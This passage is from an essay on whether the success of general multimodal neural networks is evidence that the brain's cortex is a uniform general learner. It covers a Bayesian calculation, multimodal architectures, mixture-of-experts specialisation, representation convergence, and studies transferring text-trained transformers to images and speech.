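A simple calculation shows how far success in machines could raise someone's confidence about the cortex. All the probabilities in it are invented. Let G be the claim that a simple general learner can do all the work in question, such as seeing, understanding speech and playing Go. Let H be the claim that the cortex is a simple general learner. Suppose someone thinks that H has a probability of 0.6 if G is true and 0.1 if G is false. (The 0.1 allows for a cortex that is a general learner but needs specialised help from other parts of the brain.) The overall probability of H is

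P(H) = P(H given G) × P(G) + P(H given not G) × P(not G)

If this person starts out undecided about G, with P(G) = 0.5, then

P(H) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35

Now suppose that the success of machines raises P(G) to 0.95:

P(H) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.575

This is a large increase, so the critics would be wrong to say that we can learn nothing about brains from machines. But raising P(G) can't bring P(H) above 0.6, its value when G is certain, so further progress in AI could add at most another 0.025.

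How much people should change their minds depends on how surprised they were. Someone who, like Zhu, once doubted that a general method could master Go might have started with P(G) at 0.2, and their P(H) would rise from 0.2 to 0.575. For someone already 90% sure of G, P(H) would rise only from 0.55 to 0.575.

The ceiling of 0.6 depends on what one thinks about evolution and the brain. Even if a general learner could do everything, evolution might not have relied on one. Cain notes that learning takes time and can be dangerous when survival depends on what the animal has yet to learn, and that spiders spin webs without learning how. But some empiricists argue that a theory with one way of acquiring knowledge is simpler than a theory with two. A nativist impressed by the evidence from blind people might put P(H given G) at 0.2, in which case the same machine results would raise P(H) only from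 0.15 to 0.195. If new evidence from biology persuaded the first person to raise P(H given G) from 0.6 to 0.8, P(H) would rise from 0.575 to 0.765, whereas further success in machines could not raise it above 0.6.

The ceiling also assumes that machine results bear on H only through G, so that once we know a general learner can do the work, how the machines did it makes no difference to H. This is probably not quite true. If the only general learners that succeed need hundreds of times more language than a child hears, and a learning rule that neurons can't follow, that is some reason to lower P(H given G). If it fell from 0.6 to 0.5, P(H) would be 0.48 instead of 0.575. If it fell to about 0.36, P(H) would return to its starting value of 0.35.

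The same assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. If a network learned to speak from about as many words as a child hears, using a learning rule that neurons could follow, we could reasonably raise P(H given G), and P(H) could then exceed 0.6.

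## How uniform a network for several modalities really is

The argument from machines to brains relies on networks that handle text, images and sound with little adaptation to any of them. Every such system still contains some adaptation, which engineers can put in the conversion of raw data into vectors, the training examples, the objective or the weights. Networks also develop their own internal divisions during training. This matters for the comparison with the cortex, where both sides agree that adult areas do different things but disagree about how much of the difference exists before learning starts.

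### What engineers still fit to each modality

For years engineers built a separate feature extractor for each modality. *Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the usual approach and includes among its examples the 2017 MultiModel, an early attempt to train one network on text, images and speech. Most of today's multimodal language models still use separate pretrained encoders for images and sound, which pass their vectors to the language model.

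Lau, Rehman and colleagues (2026) tried to share more in *Omni-C*, a transformer whose 12 layers use the same weights for photographs, sound and text. The steps before and after those layers still depend on the modality. Software cuts each photograph into 49 squares. It turns a ten-second sound clip into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and pitch along the other, and cuts that into 32 squares. An existing tokeniser splits text into pieces. Each modality has its own entry weights and its own small output network, called a head. The position codes, numbers that mark where each square or piece of text came from, have two dimensions for photographs and spectrograms and one for text.

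The training examples are also adapted to each modality, though less obviously. The network receives two altered copies of the same item and learns to give them similar vectors, while giving different items different ones. The researchers cropped, mirrored, recoloured and blurred photographs, hid stretches of time or bands of pitch in spectrograms, and hid random tokens in text. These choices determine which differences the network learns to ignore. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but reversing the words in "the dog chased the cat" changes the meaning. People supplied the knowledge of which alterations preserve meaning, separately for each modality.

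Lau and colleagues compared Omni-C with three networks of the same design, each trained on a single modality. Without training on the test tasks, Omni-C classified 35.7% of images correctly, against 36.4% for the image network. On sound the figures were 9.9% and 13.0%, and on text 34.7% and 42.7%. Most of the gap on text comes from one of the four tests, sorting news articles by topic, where Omni-C scored 56% and the text network 81%. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each network without changing the network itself, Omni-C did slightly better than the specialists on sound and text and about one point worse on images. So Omni-C had kept most of the useful information, but in a form that was harder to use directly.

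Although the network shared weights across images, sound and text, its vectors for the three formed separate clusters. When a single head replaced the three heads, the clusters mixed and performance fell. The training never paired a picture with its caption or its sound, so it did not push the network to give a picture of a dog and the sound of its bark similar vectors.

Much of this adaptation corresponds to the sense organs rather than the cortex. The inner ear separates sounds by pitch before the brain receives them, much as a spectrogram does. Jaegle and colleagues liken position codes to the brain's maps, in which each cell's activity stands for a particular place. All of this is compatible with a uniform cortex, since that hypothesis is about what happens after the signals arrive. The altered copies are harder to dismiss because they shape what the main network learns. An animal may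 get something similar just by moving its eyes, since one object then produces many different images, but Omni-C provides no evidence for this.

### Shuffling the pixels

Cutting a photograph into squares makes use of the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together. Jaegle and colleagues built the Perceiver to need less of this knowledge. It takes in each of an image's 50,176 pixels separately. An ordinary transformer would have to compare every pixel with every other, making about 2.5 billion comparisons in each layer. The Perceiver instead has 512 learned vectors that draw on the pixels through attention, which takes about 26 million comparisons. Most of the remaining computation takes place among those 512 vectors.

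Attention adds up contributions from all the tokens, so the order of the tokens makes no difference to the result. The network can't tell where a pixel was unless the pixel's vector includes its location. By default, the Perceiver attaches a code made from the horizontal and vertical coordinates. For each coordinate x and each of 64 frequencies f, the code contains

sin(πfx) and cos(πfx)

To test how much different networks depend on built-in knowledge of space, the researchers applied the same fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They attached the position codes before shuffling, so each pixel kept a label with its original location. The comparison included the convolutional network ResNet-50 and a vision transformer that cuts images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels.

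| Network | Accuracy on normal images (%) | Accuracy on shuffled images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.5 | 39.4 |
| Vision transformer | 76.7 | 61.7 |
| Plain transformer, images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Perceiver | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Perceiver with learned position codes | 70.9 | 70.9 |

ResNet-50 lost almost half its accuracy because its filters combine neighbouring pixels. Each filter in its first layer covers 7 by 7 pixels, and after the shuffle those 49 pixels come from all over the picture. The vision transformer lost less because it relies on neighbouring pixels only once, when it turns square patches of the picture into vectors.

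The Perceiver's unchanged score follows from its design, because the network receives only a collection of labelled pixels, which shuffling doesn't alter. The score of 78.0% is more informative, because it shows that a network without built-in neighbourhoods can match networks that have them, provided the position codes describe the layout of the image.

In the last row of the table, the network lacked even that help. Its position codes started out random, so it had to learn from the images which pixels were close together. It lost about seven points, but we can't attribute all of the loss to the missing knowledge, because this version also attended to the pixels once instead of eight times to avoid unstable training with learned codes. Jaegle and colleagues admit that they still altered the training examples in ways specific to each modality, and cropping a photograph uses knowledge of its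 layout.

In one respect, the cortex is more like ResNet-50 than the Perceiver. Most of its connections are short, and its sensory areas receive their signals in orderly maps, as the reader who questioned Byrnes pointed out. If the fibres from the eye arrived in a scrambled order, a learner with mostly short connections would presumably struggle, even if it ran the same algorithm everywhere. A uniform cortex might therefore be general only across inputs that arrive as orderly maps, and the ferret experiments weren't designed to test whether it can learn from other inputs.

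The Perceiver's results also give some idea of how much accuracy a general design loses. On a sound recognition test it scored 38.4, against 43.1 for the best specialised network, although that network scored only 37.5 without some extra training techniques. With sound and video together, it scored 44.2, against 46.2 for a system with separate networks. On three-dimensional shapes made of scattered points, it got 85.7% right, while a specialised network using additional geometric information got 91.9% and ResNet-50, whose filters are designed for grids, got 66.3%. Critics of cortical uniformity would expect these modest losses, since all the tasks involve recognising something from sensory data and none requires the network to keep track of who did what to whom.

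### Encoders that form during training

Two recent language models, Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, handle images and sound without separate encoders. In Gemma, one matrix turns each 40-millisecond slice of raw sound into a vector, and another does the same for each 48-by-48-pixel square of an image. All inputs then pass through the same 48 layers. Inkling-Small has 42 layers and uses slightly more preprocessing. Its image squares first pass through a small network, and its sound arrives as a kind of spectrogram. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, asked whether the early layers of these models learn to do the work of the missing encoders.

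The researchers first gave each model 1,000 recordings of speech together with a neutral sentence and a plain gradient image. They then replaced the sentence with, for example, an instruction to transcribe the speech, or the gradient with a real photograph. If a layer mixes modalities, this should change its vectors for the sound. In Gemma's first 12 layers the vectors hardly changed, with a similarity between the original and changed versions well above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. In later layers the similarity gradually fell. A similar test with 797 photographs and different captions gave almost the same result.

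A second experiment used OmniBench, a set of 1,142 questions meant to require both a picture and a recording. The researchers ran the question, the picture and the recording through the early layers separately and joined them after a chosen layer. Without this separation, Gemma answers 40.4% of the questions correctly and Inkling-Small 43.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Joining the modalities as late as layer 12 made almost no difference. When the researchers joined them later still, Gemma's accuracy eventually fell to the level of guessing and Inkling-Small's to about 37%.

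The second experiment is better evidence because it interferes with the computation. It showed that Inkling-Small seems to combine sound and images in the tokens that mark where one modality ends and the next begins. The first experiment had given the false impression that the model hardly combined them, because in almost every layer its vectors for sound and images barely depended on their context.

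Harwath and colleagues also looked at what the early layers compute from speech. Gemma had learned to turn the raw sound wave into something very close to a standard spectrogram by its third layer, with a similarity of 0.95. Engineers had built this step into Omni-C. Information about individual speech sounds peaked at layer 8 and information about words at layer 9, and the meaning of the whole sentence became clearer from layer 10 onwards. Encoders that learn only from speech go through similar stages.

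These implicit encoders are worse than dedicated ones at image tasks and speech transcription. Averaged over ten image tests, Gemma's tenth layer scored 58.4, while two dedicated image encoders scored 70.1 and 73.6. The early layers did well at identifying speakers and emotions, but when used to transcribe speech, they got 9.6% of the words wrong, compared with 3.6% for the best dedicated encoder. An encoder that the network learns for itself need not be worse, however. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch, some with a separate image encoder and some with just one matrix for image squares. With the same amount of computation, the two designs did about equally well, and the simpler one did slightly better when computation was limited.

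Gemma processes sounds and pictures in separate stages before combining them, much as signals in the brain pass through A1 and V1 before they reach areas that combine the senses. No one designed Gemma this way, so separate early processing in an adult brain is not by itself a reason to believe in innate specialisation. Laurence and Margolis argue instead from areas that seem to keep their function after losing their usual input, and Gemma provides no evidence about that.

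The parallel is also imperfect because the same weights in Gemma process both sounds and pictures, whereas A1 and V1 each have their own synapses. Those weights seem to have enough capacity for both. Harwath and colleagues trained smaller networks to imitate Gemma's first 12 layers on sound alone, and one with about 7% as many weights kept most of the performance.

### Separate weights for text and images

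Engineers can also give modalities their own weights, as the brain does. A common way to do this is the mixture of experts, which Ohmae and Ohmae compared to the prefrontal cortex. Several small networks, the experts, replace the second half of a transformer layer. A router multiplies each token's vector x by each expert's own vector w, and sends the token to the experts with the highest scores w·x. Training adjusts the router along with the experts, so the network learns which tokens to send to which experts. Alternatively, engineers can fix this in advance by sending all image tokens to one expert and all text tokens to another. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), a survey, places existing designs on a continuum between these two approaches.

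*Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) fixed the division in advance, giving each modality its own copy of nearly all the weights, including the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. A word could still attend to an image patch, but its query came from the text matrices and the patch's key from the image matrices. In an experiment with text and images, this network matched a fully shared one with 55.8% of the training computation. In an experiment that added speech, it needed 37.2% to match the shared network on speech. It also did better than a mixture of four experts with a learned router, particularly on images and speech. That mixture had more weights in total, so the gain can't be due only to extra weights.

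Two later studies found that learned routing works better. In Shukor and colleagues' comparison, a mixture of eight experts with a learned router outperformed a network that assigned tokens by modality. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, measured text prediction by perplexity, which is roughly the number of options left open at each prediction. Perplexity was 15.93 for a fully shared network and 15.13 for one with separate experts for text and images. A mixture with a learned router, which also had a better image encoder, reached 12.49. It also did better than a network built like Liang's. These networks all used the same amount of computation, but the one with two fixed experts had 2.3 billion weights and the mixtures typically had 13.5 billion, so part of the improvement may come from the extra weights.

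It isn't clear why the studies disagree about routing. Liang and colleagues suggest that learned routing is unstable early in training, when neither the router nor the experts have learned much. Tong and colleagues used many more experts, typically 256 small ones, and found that a few large ones did worse, which might explain why a mixture with four did poorly. The studies agree that some separation helps, at least for networks of moderate size. The advantage of the mixtures gradually shrank as Shukor and colleagues made their fully shared networks larger.

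*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining (2026)* tested which weights should be separate. The researchers trained some networks on ordinary text with plain coloured backgrounds and others on ordinary photographs with text that repeated single letters, then compared them with networks trained only on the text or only on the photographs. The fully shared network did worse than the single-modality networks on both text and images, with perplexity 0.27 higher and image error 0.054 higher. A network with separate experts but shared attention did better than the single-modality networks, with perplexity 0.21 lower and image error 0.017 lower. Separating attention as well removed most of this benefit, and separating everything removed all of it.

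The researchers attribute the losses to competition for limited capacity. But a plain background takes very little capacity to learn, so it seems more likely that training on one modality disturbs weights that the other needs. The artificial partners make the comparison clean but make it hard to say how large the effect would be with ordinary text and photographs.

### Experts that divide the work

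When the router can send any token to any expert, experts come to respond more to one modality than the other. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, sent equal numbers of image patches and text tokens through three released models and counted which experts responded most to each. Without specialisation, most experts would have been near 50% text. In Qwen3-VL, 462 experts were between 0 and 5% text, and another 433 between 60 and 65%. Gemma-4 26B, a larger relative of the model that Harwath and colleagues studied, showed a similar split. The division was less clear in Kimi-VL, possibly because it has fewer experts.

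Experts also divide by subject matter, with some responding mainly to medical images and others to satellite pictures or mathematics. Images of related things, such as jellyfish and sea slugs, tend to activate the same experts even when they look quite different. To adapt a model to a new field, Marsili and colleagues retrained only the experts that already tended to activate for it, along with the weights outside the experts. Retraining these 22% to 47% of the weights worked at least as well as retraining all of them.

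The experts' specialisation by modality varies with depth, but the pattern differs between models. Shukor and colleagues found that experts were most specialised in the early and final layers and more shared between modalities in the middle ones. In the mixture-of-experts model that Tong and colleagues examined, text experts dominated the early layers, while experts for images or for both modalities became more common in later layers. The same experts handled images whether the model was describing or generating them.

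### Separate weights and cortical areas

A gain from separate weights doesn't necessarily support the view that cortical areas are innately suited to different computations. Even a perfectly uniform cortex would have separate weights, since each area has its own synapses. The experts in a mixture start out with the same layout and learn by the same rule, as areas would in a uniform cortex. A mixture of experts is therefore arguably a better model of a uniform cortex than a transformer that uses the same weights for everything.

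There is some evidence that modalities do better with different layouts or settings, which would strengthen the critics' case. As Tong and colleagues divided their networks into smaller experts, images stopped benefiting sooner than text. They also report that language needs more weights and vision needs more data. They trained the networks to predict the next token of text but to remove noise from images. They also let patches of the same image draw on one another in both directions, while a word draws only on what came before it. Shukor and colleagues also treated images and text differently in this way because it worked better. Byrnes would call the cortical counterparts of such differences settings of one algorithm, but if the best settings depend on the modality, evolution had a reason to give cortical areas different ones.

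Specialisation that emerges from training shows that similar parts can come to do different jobs, so specialised areas in adults don't rule out a uniform start. Marsili's medical and satellite experts are a good example, since no one built categories for them into the network. But people who believe in innate specialisation also expect adult areas to be specialised, so the finding mostly removes an objection to cortical uniformity and adds little direct evidence for it.

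It also leaves out where each specialisation ends up. Experts in a mixture start out differing only in their random weights, so another training run would probably send the images to different experts. Cortical areas, by contrast, are in much the same places in everyone. Even the zones for animals and manufactured objects have the same arrangement in people born blind. Something innate must determine this, and the long-range wiring that Byrnes accepts could be enough. Fixed routing works in the same way, because engineers choose which expert receives the images and training determines what the expert does with them. The good results that Liang and colleagues had with fixed routing are therefore compatible with a uniform cortex in which genes arrange the inputs.

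### What text and images teach each other

If one learning system handles several modalities, what it learns from one might help with another. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested this by starting with 50 billion tokens of one kind of data and adding up to 200 billion of another, and found that the benefit was uneven. Adding text improved the network's answers to questions about images and the images it generated, even those generated without a written description. Training on captions, which teaches a network to understand images, helped it generate them but made it slightly worse at language. The paper attributes the decline in language to the style of captions, which differs from that of ordinary text. Training on image generation made little difference to either language or understanding.

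Adding data also lengthens training, which could explain some of the gains but not all of them, because adding image generation lengthened training just as much and helped very little. Tong and colleagues found a similar benefit from mixed data. Networks trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of video, captions or text answered such questions better than a network trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

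Learning images can improve or worsen a network's text prediction, depending on how complicated the images are. In the *Physics* experiments, text perplexity improved by 0.21 when the network also learned plain backgrounds and by 0.18 when it learned random noise. It got worse by 0.05 with video and by 0.08 with ordinary photographs. But Tong and colleagues found that adding video left text prediction as good as before or slightly better, while adding captioned images made it worse. The two studies used different data and amounts of training, so it's hard to say how much ordinary images worsen text prediction, but the effect seems small.

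A more controlled experiment in *Physics* used computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects. It removed one concept, such as yellow, from the images the network learned to generate, but kept it in the captions and questions from which the network learned to understand images. The network still could not produce yellow objects on request. Colours and shapes didn't carry over from generation to understanding either. Size, number and spatial relations partly carried over from understanding to generation, but of these only number carried over the other way, and only slightly. The same network can therefore use a concept in one task but not in another. Similarly, a single learning algorithm in the cortex would not guarantee that one area can use what another has learned, even if the two are connected.

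The researchers then restored the missing concept and continued training. Networks that had learned to draw a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than networks that had never been trained on it. On average, their accuracy during this retraining was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. This resembles the latent capacities that Makin and Krakauer find in the brain, except that the networks' capacity came from earlier training and was not there from the start.

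### Whether separate networks converge

Two modalities can end up with similar representations even when their networks share no weights. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that the representations of networks trained on different modalities become more alike as the networks grow larger and more capable, because the data all come from the same world.

Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia. For each image, one finds the k images whose vectors are nearest to it in the vision network, and for its caption, the k nearest captions in the language network. The score for the pair is

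(number of items on both lists) / k

If k is 10 and three of the ten nearest images belong to the ten nearest captions, the score is 0.3. Huh and colleagues reported that more capable language models agreed more closely with vision networks. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels (2025)* supports the hypothesis and reports that what the two kinds of network share also reflects subtle distinctions in human judgement.

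Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original test was too coarse. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be the only other car. It will then be the nearest neighbour in both networks, even if they organise cars differently. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision network, and a caption about the same model in the language network. With k at 10, the average score between modalities in their experiment fell from 0.135 for 1,024 pairs to 0.008 for 15 million. Agreement between networks trained on the same modality persisted. The score between modalities also remained stable when k grew in proportion to the collection. So vision and language networks seem to agree about broad categories but not about the details within them.

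In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the scores for network size. Most of the evidence for overall convergence then disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours survived. According to Koepke and colleagues, even this agreement is about broad categories, because in a collection of around 1,000 items, an item's nearest neighbours are not very similar to it.

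They also reported that the trend towards more agreement levelled off in recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean? (2026)* traces part of this to poor captions. Language models that did better on a test of general knowledge also agreed more with a vision network. The correlation was 0.66 across 21 models with detailed captions written by people, and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. Skill at mathematical word problems was not significantly related to agreement, which makes sense if what the networks share is mainly knowledge about visible things.

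The best pairs of vision and language networks scored above 0.3 in this study, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same modality. The agreement was also confined to about 100 of the several thousand dimensions in each representation. The study used samples of 1,024 pairs, as Huh and colleagues did, so it doesn't test the objection that agreement disappears at a finer scale.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis may also apply to brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment (2025)* reasons that if brains share the representation of the world that networks converge on, whatever makes networks converge should also make them more like brains. This would fit the resemblance between transformers and the language cortex that Ohmae and Ohmae describe. But it would not help the case for a single cortical algorithm. If any sufficiently capable learner arrives at much the same representation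 because it learns about the same world, learners with different algorithms can have similar representations, as with the five that Saxe and colleagues tested. To the extent that the hypothesis is true, similar activity in a network and a brain tells us less about how either learns.

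## What happens when a trained network is given a new kind of input

Networks such as Omni-C and Gemma learn from every modality they will later process. In the rewired ferrets, by contrast, signals from the eye reached tissue that normally processes sound. In the closest experiments with networks, engineers train a network on one modality, usually text, and then give it another. The conclusions they can draw depend on how much of the network they retrain and how far the first training had gone when the input changed.

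### Photographs in a network trained on text

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, started with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They froze the matrices in both halves of every layer, keeping the values learned from text. They trained only a new entry matrix, a new output matrix, the position codes and the numbers that rescale each vector inside the layers. For small photographs, these were about 107,000 of the network's 124 million weights, or 0.086%. Tokens could exchange information only through attention matrices that GPT-2 had learned from text.

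The new inputs included photographs, handwritten digits, strings of bits, nested arithmetic on lists of numbers, and proteins, given as sequences of amino acids. In one of the bit tasks, the network saw five long strings and then one of them again with half its bits hidden. It restored the missing bits without error.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, so guessing is right 10% of the time. The 12-layer network classified 68.2% of the photographs correctly when its body was frozen after training on text, 72.5% when it was frozen after training on images, and 61.7% when it was frozen with random weights. Training on text therefore helped with photographs, though less than training on images did. With proteins, the text-trained body was the most accurate at 12.7%, followed by the random one at 9.3% and the image-trained one at 7.5%. Lu and colleagues suggest that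 proteins are more like language because they consist of separate units with something like a grammar.

The score for random weights is surprisingly high. The main body had learned nothing in that case, but the small trained parts around it could still use its output. Fairly good performance on a new modality is therefore weak evidence that the main body has learned to process it.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether text-trained weights help only because they differ in size from the usual random weights. They drew random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's. This raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 91.7% to 97.2%, close to the 98.0% reached with text-trained weights. It also recovered most of the gain on list arithmetic, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 56.5%. So GPT-2 had learned something from text that was useful for photographs, but on some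 other tasks most of the benefit came from the sizes of the weights.

The paper's best-known comparison is also its least fair, because the two networks differed greatly in size. The frozen network, trained on text, had 36 layers and scored 72.1% on CIFAR-10, while the transformer trained entirely on the photographs had three layers and scored 70.3%. The small difference in scores therefore doesn't show that training on text works better than training on the photographs. Lu and colleagues used such a small transformer because larger ones were unstable or overfitted when trained from scratch on so few photographs. With 12 layers, the frozen network scored 68.2%, below the three-layer transformer.

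### The learning rate

The instability had a simpler cause, the learning rate (η), which scales each correction. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* that Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for nearly every task. They then repeated four of those tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, ran each version three times, and chose the best rate using examples kept out of both training and the final test. They also fixed the list arithmetic software, which had cut off long sequences and left out closing brackets, making many of the problems impossible to solve.

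All the networks in their comparison had 12 layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Starting weights and training | List arithmetic | Handwritten digits | Photographs in squares | Photographs pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, body frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| From text, body frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, everything trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
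| From text, everything trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

The learning rate of 0.001 was just below the point at which training the whole network fails. It worked well for the frozen networks but poorly for the others. When Lu and colleagues unfroze the text-trained network at that rate, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 32.9%, so freezing seemed to protect something valuable. With a better rate, the same kind of network reached 77.7%.

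Rothermel and colleagues confirmed part of the original finding, that a frozen body trained on text did better than a frozen random one on all four tasks. But a text-trained network matched or beat one trained from scratch only when they fine-tuned all of it. Even then, training on text made no real difference to list arithmetic or to photographs split into squares. It improved results by 5.8 percentage points when the photographs were given as 1,024 separate pixels, possibly because the network had learned from text to connect tokens that are far apart. Rothermel and colleagues leave open what makes a task benefit from training on text.

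### Newer networks and larger gains

Two later studies found that training on text also helps with larger collections of images. In one experiment, *Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2025) copied BERT's layers into an image network and trained it on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The researchers cut each image into 196 squares and trained a new entry matrix for them. In one version, BERT's layers stayed frozen. In the other, they were frozen for the first 2,000 steps, so that the new parts could adjust to them, and then trained with everything else. Both versions were more accurate than a network trained from scratch.

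Gupta and colleagues attribute this to BERT's knowledge of meaning. The experiment can't establish that, because trained weights differ from random ones in many other ways, including their magnitude. Gupta and colleagues tested the transfer only on image classification, and most of their paper is about training on several modalities together.

Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, trained GPT-2 on images, starting from either text-trained or random weights, with a new entry layer in both cases. Starting from text-trained weights raised accuracy from 86.0% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10, from 58.0% to 60.4% on a similar collection with 100 categories, and from 66.5% to 68.8% on ImageNet. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, a larger and more recent language model, the gains were 9.7, 15.4 and 3.7 percentage points.

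The large gains for LLaMA are partly due to a poor baseline. When it started from random weights, it got only 79.7% on CIFAR-10, less than the smaller GPT-2 did. A large network is hard to train on 50,000 photographs, and pretraining on text may have helped mainly by giving it a workable starting point. Luo and Shen also trained the pretrained and randomly initialised networks under identical conditions. This doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because Rothermel and colleagues had shown that a single learning rate can favour one of the two. Luo and Shen tried several rates only when testing a different part of their method.

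Luo and Shen assigned each photograph a random category and trained GPT-2 to reproduce the assignments, which it could do only by memorising them. When pretrained on text, it learned 93.9% of the labels on CIFAR-10, compared with 34.2% from random weights. Knowing what dogs or lorries look like doesn't help with random labels, so text pretraining seems to make a network easier to train even when there is nothing meaningful to learn. But the gap was much smaller on another collection, with 200 categories, where the network reached 95.3% with text pretraining and 94.2% from random weights. The low score from random weights on CIFAR-10 may therefore have more to do with the training settings than with a lack of text pretraining.

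Luo and Shen's most interesting result for the comparison with the cortex comes from training only part of the network. When they trained only the first five of GPT-2's 24 layers on correctly labelled photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.5%, compared with 87.1% when they trained all the layers and 73.9% when they trained only the first. The later layers could apparently process photographs with weights largely unchanged from training on text, provided that the early layers had learned to supply suitable vectors. Luo and Shen tested only images and left sound and video to later work.

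### Brackets before photographs

If knowledge of the world explained these gains, a network should gain nothing from training on data that don't describe the world. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ) < >, with 64 kinds of bracket. They hid some of the closing brackets and trained an image transformer to fill them in, which requires keeping track of which brackets are still open. A table converted each bracket into a fixed random vector that the network could take as input. The researchers then discarded the table and the output layer, and trained the network on ImageNet in the usual way.

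The brackets made up only 1% of the training examples, but accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. Shinnick and colleagues estimate that the brackets were as useful as 28% of the photographs. The same number of abstract pictures based on fractals raised accuracy only to 78.1%, and lowered it on several smaller collections. The brackets mainly affected the network's later layers, whereas ordinary training on images matters most for the early ones. This fits Luo and Shen's finding that the later layers could keep what they had learned from text.

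So a network can transfer ways of combining tokens that can be useful for images, even if it has never learned anything about visible things. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from experiments that varied the text a language model learned from. It describes reasoning abilities as a foundation that transfers from text to vision. The text's meaning probably also contributes, at least in joint training, where Gupta and colleagues found that text unrelated to the images did not help.

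Much of the gain does not require learning. Shinnick and colleagues also tested a method that sets the starting attention weights by rule, using a simple diagonal pattern often found in trained networks. This raised ImageNet accuracy to 78.7%, achieving about two thirds of the improvement from brackets, and did slightly better than brackets on CIFAR-10. A genome too small to list every connection could still contain a rule of this kind. The result therefore supports a modest version of evolutionary pretraining, in which evolution provides a good starting pattern and learning fills in the details.

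### Speech through one matrix

The evidence against frozen networks seems to conflict with a November 2026 study, *Are All Models Multimodal?*, in which Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues connected a frozen speech encoder to a frozen language model. They trained only one matrix between the two, with a rescaling step on each side. Using the encoder from Whisper-Small, a speech recognition system, and the language model Gemma-3-4B, they trained about two million weights on 960 hours of people reading aloud. The combination got 2.98% of the words wrong on clear recordings and 7.31% on harder ones, compared with 4.05% and 8.36% for Whisper's own output network.

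Kielian and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show an advantage over Whisper, because Whisper had not trained on these recordings. Moonshine, a second encoder that had trained on them, did better with its own output network than with any of its connections to a language model. Gemma-3-4B had also trained on images, so speech was not its first non-text input. But Gemma-2-2B, which had trained only on text, did nearly as well with Whisper's encoder, at 3.24% and 8.02%.

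The study only partly answers the question in its title. The encoder had already learned to process speech, and the researchers did not try raw sound. The language model had to write English, which it could already do. In Rothermel's experiments, the frozen body had to do most of the visual processing itself, which explains why freezing reduced performance so much more there. Kielian's system resembles a connection between a trained auditory area and trained language areas more than it resembles the rewired ferret. The study also covers only one task in one language, with one training run for each version.

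The researchers then tried to pass speech to a second language model, using a matrix that translated the first model's input vectors into the second's. When they fitted this matrix to the vectors for words that the two models shared, the second model could use the translated words almost as well as its own, but it could not use speech sent through the same matrix. With 113 matrices fitted only to words or text, almost none of the 628,167 transcripts had even half the words right. A matrix fitted to vectors from one speech encoder worked, with 3.22% of words wrong in the best case, but usually failed completely with vectors from the other encoder. One matrix fitted to vectors from both encoders worked for both.

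The frozen language model could turn the vectors for speech into the right text, even though they pointed in directions quite unlike those for any word. It could do so only after the researchers had trained the route into the model on speech, because a route that carried words well did not automatically carry this new kind of signal. This qualifies the idea that a general learner can use any input that reaches it.

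### What the network loses

Fine-tuning the whole network avoids some of these limits, but it can destroy what the network learned earlier. In *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a separate copy of an ImageNet-trained transformer on each of four tasks. They then checked how well each copy's vectors still separated the categories of CIFAR-10, which none of the copies had been trained on.

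Copies fine-tuned on other photographs, or on images projected onto a sphere, separated the categories as well as before or better. Copies fine-tuned on sound clips, or on electrical signals from muscles during hand gestures, separated them much less well, with sound causing the largest decline. Longer training worsened the separation for every task except the one with ordinary photographs. The decline was smaller when the researchers trained the new entry layer alone before training the whole network.

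Earlier training can also hinder learning of the new task. Ma and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which training from scratch on some new modalities worked better than fine-tuning. So a single learning algorithm doesn't guarantee that a network can switch easily between modalities, because its learned weights may suit the old modality too well.

### Ferrets, blind adults and training regimes

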